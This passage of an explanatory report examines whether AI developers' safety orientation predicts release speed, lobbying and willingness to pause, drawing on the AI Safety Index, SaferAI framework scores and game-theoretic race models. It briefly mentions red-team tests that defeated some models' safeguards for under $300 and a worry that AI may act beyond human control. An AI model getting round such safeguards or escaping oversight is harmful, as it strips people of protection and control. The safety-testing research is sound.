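# How the safety orientation of AI developers affects deployment speed, lobbying and the ability to pause

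## What is claimed about safety-focused and other AI companies?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, reason and operate a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability of its day. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote that year's *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts. They also describe why such models cause alarm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in cyberattacks. A more speculative worry is that AI systems may one day act outside anyone's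 control.

Some companies that build frontier models present themselves as unusually worried about these outcomes. A common account of the industry uses this difference to sort developers into two groups. Specialist labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from AI models, and their founders talked about catastrophe from the beginning. Large technology firms such as Google, Microsoft and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses and, on this account, see AI as the next product. Because the large firms worry less, the argument goes, they release systems sooner, fight regulation harder and would be less likely to stop in an emergency.

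That is a premise and three predictions, and the predictions can fail separately. A company could rush its releases and still support strict laws.

### Three claims that could be false

Testing the predictions requires a name for the thing that supposedly makes the difference. A company's safety orientation is the weight it gives to severe risks from advanced AI when it makes decisions, whatever it says in public. With that term, the claims are these:

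1. Less safety-oriented companies release comparable models sooner. Two models are comparable if they stand about equally close to the frontier on the day they come out. The natural measure of "sooner" is the release lag, the time between the end of a model's training and its release to customers. If careful and careless companies have the same lags, the claim is false.

2. Less safety-oriented companies oppose binding regulation more. A rule is binding if a regulator or court can enforce it, which nobody can do with a voluntary pledge. Opposition may be open lobbying against a bill. It may also be an amendment that empties the bill, money for its opponents' election campaigns, or support for preemption, in which a weak federal law overrides stronger state laws. The fair test compares companies on the same bill, and the claim fails if their positions do not follow their safety orientation.

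3. Less safety-oriented companies make an emergency pause harder. A pause is a temporary stop, and it is an emergency pause if it has to happen within days or weeks because someone has found evidence of severe danger. A company can make that harder by refusing or stalling, or because its business cannot stop quickly even if its managers want to. The claim fails if safety-focused companies face obstacles just as large. There is an obvious candidate: a lab that sells nothing but AI has no other income while it waits.

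For each claim to hold, safety orientation must also cause the difference. There are too few companies to separate its effect statistically from the other differences between, say, Meta and Anthropic. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from particular decisions and what the people who made them lost by doing so.

### The companies

The same names come up in nearly every dispute about these claims.

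- Anthropic, a specialist lab, makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.
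- OpenAI, also a specialist lab, makes ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and that nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation owned 26% of the company in October 2025, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The company has since taken a first step towards a stock market listing, as Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) recounts.
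- Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising.
- Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and lives on advertising too. Mark Zuckerberg's holding companies have about 56.1% of the shareholder votes, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders.
- Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and for years relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*. In November the company announced a batch of its own models in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).
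- xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok models and has been part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026. AI brought in $3.2 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, against $11.4 billion from the satellite internet service Starlink, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX招股书详解* (2026), a Chinese digest of the company's prospectus. Musk's majority of the votes lets him decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval, as SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) warns investors.
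- The leading Chinese developers are of both kinds. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is an e-commerce and cloud computing group. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, is a specialist lab, as are Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and Zhipu, the maker of GLM.

Some large technology firms also own parts of the specialist labs. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic is also SpaceX's largest customer for AI computing power, paying $1.25 billion a month according to Huxiu. So a large technology firm can profit from a specialist lab's releases and lose money if that lab pauses.

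### The stages at which a company can stop

"Pause" is an ambiguous word because a model passes through several stages, and a company can stop at any of them.

Developers first train a model. In pre-training, they feed it enormous amounts of text, images or other data, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, as Bengio and colleagues describe. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until it meets their specifications. A company can abandon a training run partway through or decline to start the next one. Either way, its expensive chips sit idle or move to other work, but it keeps earning money from the models already on sale.

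A company's staff can use a finished model before any customer sees it, including to develop its successor. Outsiders have few ways to tell whether this internal use has stopped.

Release is the most visible stage, and it can be more or less open. A company may give a model only to selected organisations, which is a restricted release, or sell access to everyone through its own servers. It may also publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause on general release still allows restricted release and internal use.

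Last, a company can withdraw a model that people already use. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can cut off access within minutes, but this breaks whatever customers have built on it. A company can't withdraw a model with open weights, because the copies are on other people's machines. Developers may also have trained smaller "student" models on a closed model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and these keep working after the original is withdrawn.

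The kind of pause that helps depends on the danger. Withholding a release keeps a model from criminals who would use it to break into computers. It does much less to prevent the model from behaving badly inside the company that made it, or from helping to build something more dangerous faster. A company can therefore announce a real pause that doesn't address the danger, and two companies that have both "paused" may have done very different things.

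### Concern, size and nearness to the frontier

Three properties of AI companies do not always go together: how much a company cares about severe risk, how large and diversified it is, and how close its models are to the frontier. It is therefore useful to separate them, which a simple contrast between worried labs and careless large companies fails to do.

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and quoted Zuckerberg calling Muse Wonder, launched that quarter, "our first frontier model". By that description, one of the richest companies in the world had spent years behind much smaller labs. A company trying to catch up has a reason to hurry, whatever its views on catastrophe. If Meta turned out to have shorter release lags than Anthropic, this would fit the first claim, but it would fit the catching-up explanation equally well. Comparing how the same company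 behaves when it is behind and when it is ahead would help separate the two explanations.

xAI shows that size and diversification can change while the person in charge stays the same. It started as a specialist lab, absorbed Musk's social network X in 2025, and within another year was one division of a company that launches rockets and sells internet access. A classification by type of company would have moved it from the worried camp to the careless one in under three years. Nothing in those mergers altered how much weight Musk gives to severe risk. Google DeepMind is awkward for the contrast too. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI as Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did, from inside one of the largest companies in existence.

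Anthropic professes more concern about safety than any other AI company, yet it works at the frontier. Its listing in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. On this reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

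Anthropic is not diversified, which matters most for the third claim. If Meta switched off its AI models, it would still sell advertising, whereas Anthropic would have almost nothing to sell. Anthropic did have about $131 billion in cash, by Mowshowitz's count, before the money from the listing came in. Diversification supposedly marks a company as careless, but it could reduce the financial cost of stopping.

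### Where the contrast came from, and the charge that it is marketing

The founders of the specialist labs were the first to contrast safety-focused companies with others, and they compared themselves with whoever was ahead at the time. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two founded OpenAI with others later that year. Frazier (2026) relates in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that Amodei later left OpenAI because he feared that it, too, did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. He went on to co-found Anthropic. This time the supposedly careless company was another specialist lab, so the division between specialists and large firms looks like a later simplification of a dispute that was not really about size.

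In a passage quoted by Frazier, a legal scholar, Anthropic still describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, "safety-focused labs" should be at the frontier rather than "developers less focused on safety". Whether that bet slows the race or speeds it up is a separate dispute. Frazier thinks Amodei's views deserve attention but advises some scepticism, since Amodei has a large financial interest in how people see the company.

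Others reject the label. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatories disagree about how fast AI should advance. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants the race to superintelligence to stop, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to go faster. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also highlights Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in how people regard closed ones. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded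 xAI.

Those interests are worth knowing, but they do not answer the accusation. The organisers describe "Anthropic and its rivals" as racing to build superintelligence, and object that Anthropic alone uses a reputation for safety to its advantage while doing so. A better reply is that the accusation, even if entirely correct, would show a gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct, but not that Meta or Microsoft is at least as careful as Anthropic.

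The prospectus offers a partial check on the marketing theory, because it is where a company courts investors most directly. If safety were mainly a sales pitch to them, it should be prominent there. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lichtenberg does note that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither the warning nor its brevity is strong evidence of what the managers believe. The safety label may well do more to attract researchers and win over legislators than to sell shares. In that case it could be both useful to the company and sincere, and only Anthropic's conduct when safety requires major sacrifices would show how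 far the sincerity goes.

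## How can a company's safety orientation be measured?

Companies rarely face decisions in which they have to give up a great deal for safety, and outsiders may hear of these decisions late or not at all. People who compare companies therefore mostly use published policies, test reports, research papers, legal structures and answers to questionnaires, which are available all year round. Outsiders cannot see how much weight managers give to severe risks. This evidence is useful only to the extent that it correlates with that weight, and some of it probably doesn't.

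### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, AI in particular. Its July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment covers the tests that a company runs, or lets outsiders run, on its leading models.
- Current Harms covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, military work and the company's record of incidents.
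- Safety Frameworks covers the published policies on dangerous capabilities.
- Existential Safety covers plans and research for AI that may match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers ten kinds of openness, from publishing a model's standing instructions to taking part in debates on new laws.

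The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. They also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside reviewers read the evidence and gave a letter grade for each domain in which they had expertise. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades into domain scores, and the domain scores into an overall score, using the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

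| Company | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
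| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Zhipu uses the name Z.ai abroad, and Mistral is a French developer of open-weight models. The reviewers graded against an absolute standard, which is why Anthropic received a C+ despite ranking first.

The scores distinguish groups of companies better than they distinguish companies with similar scores. Google DeepMind is further ahead of Meta than it is behind Anthropic, and the reviewers' comments on companies above the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta are very different in tone from their comments on those below it. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind is harder to interpret because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed with one another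 by more than that. The institute's report also lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text.

### Company type is a poor substitute

By these scores, the large technology firms are slightly more safety-oriented than the specialists. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, which belong to large technology firms, average 1.40, while the other six companies average 1.21. This is the opposite of what the common account assumes when it infers a company's safety orientation from its type.

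But xAI is now part of SpaceX. Counting it among the large firms lowers their average to 1.21 and raises the average of the remaining five to 1.32, which reverses the order.

Company type accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) if xAI counts as a specialist, and half that if it counts as part of a large firm. The specialists include both the highest score and the two lowest.

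Whether a company is American accounts for about half of the variance in scores. This doesn't show that American managers worry more about safety, because the five American companies are also the only ones of the nine with a published safety framework, and they include the three whose models led the field. Chinese companies work under binding national rules, and voluntary pledges are less customary among them. The institute explained this to its reviewers so that they could allow for it, but it is unclear how far they did.

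People who contrast specialist labs with large firms usually have American companies in mind, and the contrast fits the scores better within that group. The specialists average 1.86 against 1.67 for the large firms if xAI is counted as a specialist, and 2.47 against 1.33 if it is counted as a large firm. But each average covers only two or three companies, and the second comparison mostly reflects Anthropic and OpenAI scoring higher than Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind, at 2.01, is much closer to OpenAI than to Meta. It is simpler to use each company's own score, regardless of its type.

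### The circularity problem

The scores can't be used directly to test the three claims, because they already include some of the behaviour that the claims are supposed to predict. One of the Information Sharing indicators is a company's engagement with AI safety laws, and its evidence sheet lists positions on individual bills. The reviewers credited Anthropic for its engagement and criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for theirs. A finding that high scorers lobby less against regulation would therefore partly reflect how the scores are calculated.

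The reviewers also marked companies down for weakening their pledges to pause, under both Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, so a high score isn't independent evidence that a company is likely to pause.

The size of the distortion depends on unpublished weights. If all indicators within a domain counted equally, policy engagement would make up one tenth of one sixth of the overall score, or less than 2%. The reviewers were free to give it more weight, and their comments on Information Sharing discuss it at length.

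The remedy is to drop the affected domains, and which ones those are depends on the claim:

- For lobbying, Information Sharing has to go.
- For pausing, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety have to go.
- For release speed, Risk Assessment is the awkward one. Testing takes time, so a company that tests thoroughly before release will tend to release later, and using the one to explain the other explains very little.

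Risk Assessment, Current Harms, and Governance and Accountability can therefore be used for both lobbying and pausing. Converting their letter grades back into numbers and averaging them gives Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 2.00, Meta 1.10, Alibaba 0.80, Z.ai 0.57, xAI and DeepSeek 0.23 each, and Mistral 0. The order is the same as before, except that xAI and DeepSeek now tie and Alibaba and Z.ai, whose earlier scores were 0.01 apart, swap places. Moving xAI to the other group still turns the large firms' small lead into a small deficit.

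So the circular parts do not produce the ranking by themselves. They may still have influenced the other grades, however, because every reviewer received the complete evidence for all domains. A reviewer who had just read about a company's lobbying may have graded its whistleblower policy a little more harshly.

The three remaining domains also have faults. Current Harms mixes severe risks with matters such as privacy and children's safety, which a company might handle badly for reasons unrelated to its views on catastrophe. Governance and Accountability gives credit for legal forms that bind a company to a public purpose, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, while the entries for Google DeepMind and Meta contain little more than their for-profit status. This domain can be used to compare individual companies, but using it to compare specialist labs with large firms would be circular in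 another way, because the score partly reflects legal forms that differ between the two groups.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

A narrower method is to assess only what companies commit to in their safety frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, did this for twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They took their 65 criteria from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest harm it is willing to accept, for example as a number of deaths.

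Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One researcher first scored three of the groups and a second first scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

| Company | Main business | Framework score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | 34% |
| OpenAI | AI models | 33% |
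| G42 | technology group in Abu Dhabi | 24% |
| Meta | social media and advertising | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | part of Alphabet | 20% |
| Microsoft | software and cloud computing | 18% |
| Amazon | retail and cloud computing | 18% |
| xAI | AI models, now part of SpaceX | 16% |
| Nvidia | chips | 16% |
| Magic | AI models for programming | 11% |
| Naver | internet services in South Korea | 10% |
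| Cohere | AI models for businesses | 8% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard. But a framework that combined the best provisions from the twelve existing frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could score much higher by copying one another. The largest gap is in governance. Only Anthropic describes in any detail an executive in charge of AI risk, and seven companies don't mention internal audits.

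Company type is again a weak guide. If xAI is counted as a specialist, the five specialist labs average 20% and the seven other companies average 18%. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the specialists' average falls to 12%.

This ranking puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute places it well behind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's left more to discretion. They don't conclude that Meta was more careful in practice, and the ranking doesn't show that, since a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, a published summary of its tests.

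The framework scores have three other weaknesses as a measure of orientation:

- They are already partly out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions that the researchers read.
- SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this.
- The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its own Safety Frameworks domain, so if the two agree there, this isn't independent confirmation.

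The scoring also treats a commitment to pause as part of a good framework, which brings back the circularity for the third claim.

### What companies do

Conduct would be a better measure. Safety research is the easiest conduct to count because it results in publications. The Future of Life Institute extended a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, and counted the papers relevant to extreme risks that each company published from 2023 to May 2026. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and four from Alibaba. The other four companies had none.

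Research takes money and scarce specialists' time, so these numbers are harder to fake than a policy. They also put a large technology firm ahead of OpenAI. But the count doesn't adjust for the size of a company's research staff, gives minor and major papers equal weight, and leaves out unpublished work. The yearly figures may be more informative than the totals. Anthropic went from 11 papers in 2024 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind fell from 13 in 2023 to 11 and then 9 over the next two years.

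Safety staffing should also be a good measure, because salaries are an ongoing cost that a company can cut whenever it stops caring about safety. The institute's questionnaire asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai reported at least ten people, but described their work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. Even complete answers would need to be compared with each company's total staff.

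Resignations by safety researchers are a more visible but more ambiguous measure. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week in February 2026, warning of risks. This could mean that the two companies had become less careful, but only a company that employs safety researchers can lose them. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a lack of resignations there would not show that the company was careful.

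Another measure is whether a company keeps its commitments. Anthropic publishes a dated log of progress on its safety goals. In July 2026 it said it had met its goal of a roadmap for policymakers. It reworded another goal, on how soon it must update the public version of the document describing its model's intended character. It also said it doubted that isolated computer networks, a security measure it had planned to explore, would be feasible within a year or two. Such a log lets outsiders see when a goal changes, although the company is assessing its own progress.

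A count of kept promises would mislead unless it weighted each promise by how demanding it is, because a company that promises less can more easily keep its word. In the institute's questionnaire, Google DeepMind described its safety framework as fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. SaferAI had rated OpenAI's framework at 33% and an earlier version of Google DeepMind's at 20%. OpenAI had promised more but reported being further from finishing, though it may simply have been more candid.

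Testing a company's models measures results directly, so it doesn't depend on what the company discloses or how well it writes. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to defeat the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of xAI's and Google's were each defeated for under $300. However, the test covers only misuse by outsiders, and the Google model was older than Anthropic's, which may explain some of the difference.

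### Objections to the index

Critics of the index can point out that its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the index's reviewers share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told the press that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an organisation that lobbies for AI regulation.

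The index could favour companies that agree with the institute. This would matter more than a general pessimism about AI, which would lower every company's grades but leave their order unchanged. Three indicators under Information Sharing give credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire, for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute had organised, and for having leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. These indicators measure what a company says and whether it cooperates with one nonprofit, which is a further reason to leave out that domain, even in a test of release speed.

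The index also rewards disclosure more reliably than conduct. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices secret, and that it has to assume official reports are true. For example, it could not assess how well companies protect their model files from theft, because they rarely publish such information. Openness can also lower a company's score. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work on a model only after many of its own staff were already using it. The index criticises OpenAI for this timing, while companies that didn't disclose theirs avoided that criticism.

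Over time, companies' disclosures may also become a less reliable guide to their conduct. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. If it succeeds, they will start with the cheapest and most visible improvements, such as writing a whistleblower policy, before more expensive ones, such as delaying a release.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose business users can build in the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is a risk. The claim about open models has some merit. One indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from disabling a model's safeguards by training it further, and no developer can prevent this once the weights are public.

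Openness explains little of Mistral's last place in the index. Alibaba and Z.ai also publish weights, and both got a C- for Current Harms where Mistral got an F. Open weights even count in a developer's favour, as a form of access for outside researchers. Mistral could also publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy while keeping its models open, but it has not produced a framework despite signing an international pledge to do so. The concern about concentrated power is a serious argument about what safety requires, but it doesn't show that the index is wrong about how much weight Mistral gives to catastrophic risk. The company's chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks a distraction tactic.

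### What a fair test needs

Even a good safety score is not enough to show that safety orientation slows releases. Suppose the three companies with the highest scores, out of the nine, are also the three slowest to release. There are 84 ways to pick three companies out of nine, so if scores and release lags were unrelated, this would happen by luck only once in 84 times. But those three companies also have some of the most capable models, which need the most testing, and that could explain the longer lags instead.

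A fair comparison of how long developers spend on safety testing would start with similar models, released within a few months of each other and on similar terms. A developer whose model is well behind those already on sale adds less danger by releasing it, and can reasonably spend less time testing it. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it deserves more testing time.

A good comparison would also hold size and frontier position constant. With so few companies, this means choosing pairs, and no pair differs a lot in safety orientation alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both at the frontier and have similar safety scores, but OpenAI is a specialist and Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, so they are a good pair for studying the effect of size. Anthropic and OpenAI are both specialists at the frontier, but their scores differ by only 0.38. Google DeepMind and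 Meta have the same kind of revenue and their scores differ by 0.69, but Meta spent years catching up to the frontier.

Changes within one company are therefore especially useful, since its business and owners often stay the same while something else changes. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave up its original commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Comparing its releases before and after that date can show whether the commitment had been holding any back. Meta replaced its AI leadership in 2025, and its grade in the index then rose from a D to a D+. If its release lags also grew, that would fit the first claim, unless they grew only once its models reached the frontier.

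Comparisons between editions work only if the measure stays the same. The institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which helps, but xAI's fall from a D to an F is still hard to interpret. SpaceX bought the company between the two editions, and for the first time xAI did not return the questionnaire. The institute also added an indicator on safety incidents just after the public learned that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

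The evidence used to score a company's orientation should also be older than the conduct it is used to predict, so the June 2026 scores are best tested on decisions from the second half of the year. Researchers should also compare any change at one company with what a rival did over the same months. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause, and someone studying only one of them might have attributed the change to a new manager or owner.

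## What do models of a technology race predict?

Economists can use a mathematical model to vary how much a company fears a catastrophe while holding its size and its distance from the frontier fixed, which they can't do with real companies. The results depend on the assumptions, so both deserve equal attention. Most models of the AI race treat companies as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. The models make different assumptions about whose work creates the danger, and those assumptions largely determine how much a single careful company can achieve.

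### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

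Suppose one team has capability c = 0.6 and chooses safety level s = 0.8, while another has c = 0.5 and chooses s = 0.5. Their scores (c − s) are −0.2 and 0, so the less capable team wins and the chance of disaster is 50%. The more capable team can win only by cutting its safety level below 0.6. If it cuts to 0.59, the chance of disaster falls to 41%, because it is still more careful than its rival. A lab that joins a race to make it safer is reasoning this way.

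The rival can also cut safety precautions. How much the teams cut depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if another team's does. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader's safety is s and its lead is Δ, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader goes no higher than that. In the example the lead is 0.1. With e = 1, the leader's safety drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. With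 e = 0.1, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

A lab that expects its rivals to use a successful AI badly has more enmity than one that trusts them, and will accept more risk to beat them. Altman's wish in 2015 for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first is a mild example. Enmity is different from indifference to catastrophe, since every team in this model fears catastrophe equally.

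The number of teams and the information they have matter as well. If capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
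| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that cuts corners may then be giving up safety in a race it would have won anyway.

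All these teams play to win. If one team commits to caution instead, the risk of disaster can fall a great deal in a two-team race but rise when there are more teams. If the leader in the example publicly commits to s = 0.8 and keeps its word, the rival wins with any safety below 0.7 and has no reason to go much lower, so the chance of disaster is about 30% instead of 90%. If there is also a third team with c = 0.45, it and the rival race each other. The better of the two leads by only 0.05, so with e = 1 the chance of disaster is 95%, compared with 90% if the careful team had raced.

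### Slowing down together

Teams in that model choose once, whereas real companies watch one another and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a pause by the second-place firm does not change the current risk.

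The two economists compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The firm in front may run ahead for a while, then waits for its rival. If they draw level close enough to the threshold, both let safety catch up and then advance together at speed g. If safety is too far behind, they would lose more by waiting than they would gain, so they race even under the pacing strategy.

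Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on three rates. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing carries a constant rate of disaster, λ.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

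Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. When both firms speed up, each gains α on its own progress and loses β on the other's, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger exceeds this gain, both would be better off pacing. But a firm that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. So between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down alone.

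Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and λ = 0.9, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe permanently. If the rival races regardless, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing at once earns it 0.3448, which is 1.5% more and enough to keep the race going.

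Models differ on whether enough danger rules out permanent racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence as a contest to move first, and concludes that a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop it. Much depends on whether a firm would reduce the danger by stopping. If its rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, the firm faces the same danger whether or not it stops, so the danger gives it no reason to stop.

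Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can race unnoticed until then and build a lead before its rival reacts. With g = ½ and a six-month delay before deployment, the secret lead is worth three months of work at full speed. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. A long release lag can therefore make rivals less willing to slow down, even though it looks like a sign of care. Fudenberg and Koh suggest revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

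This seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest, but that finding applies to teams that choose their level of safety once and can use the information only to judge how many corners to cut. Firms that meet repeatedly can use it to check whether a rival has slowed down, and then match what it does.

### Counting only part of the danger

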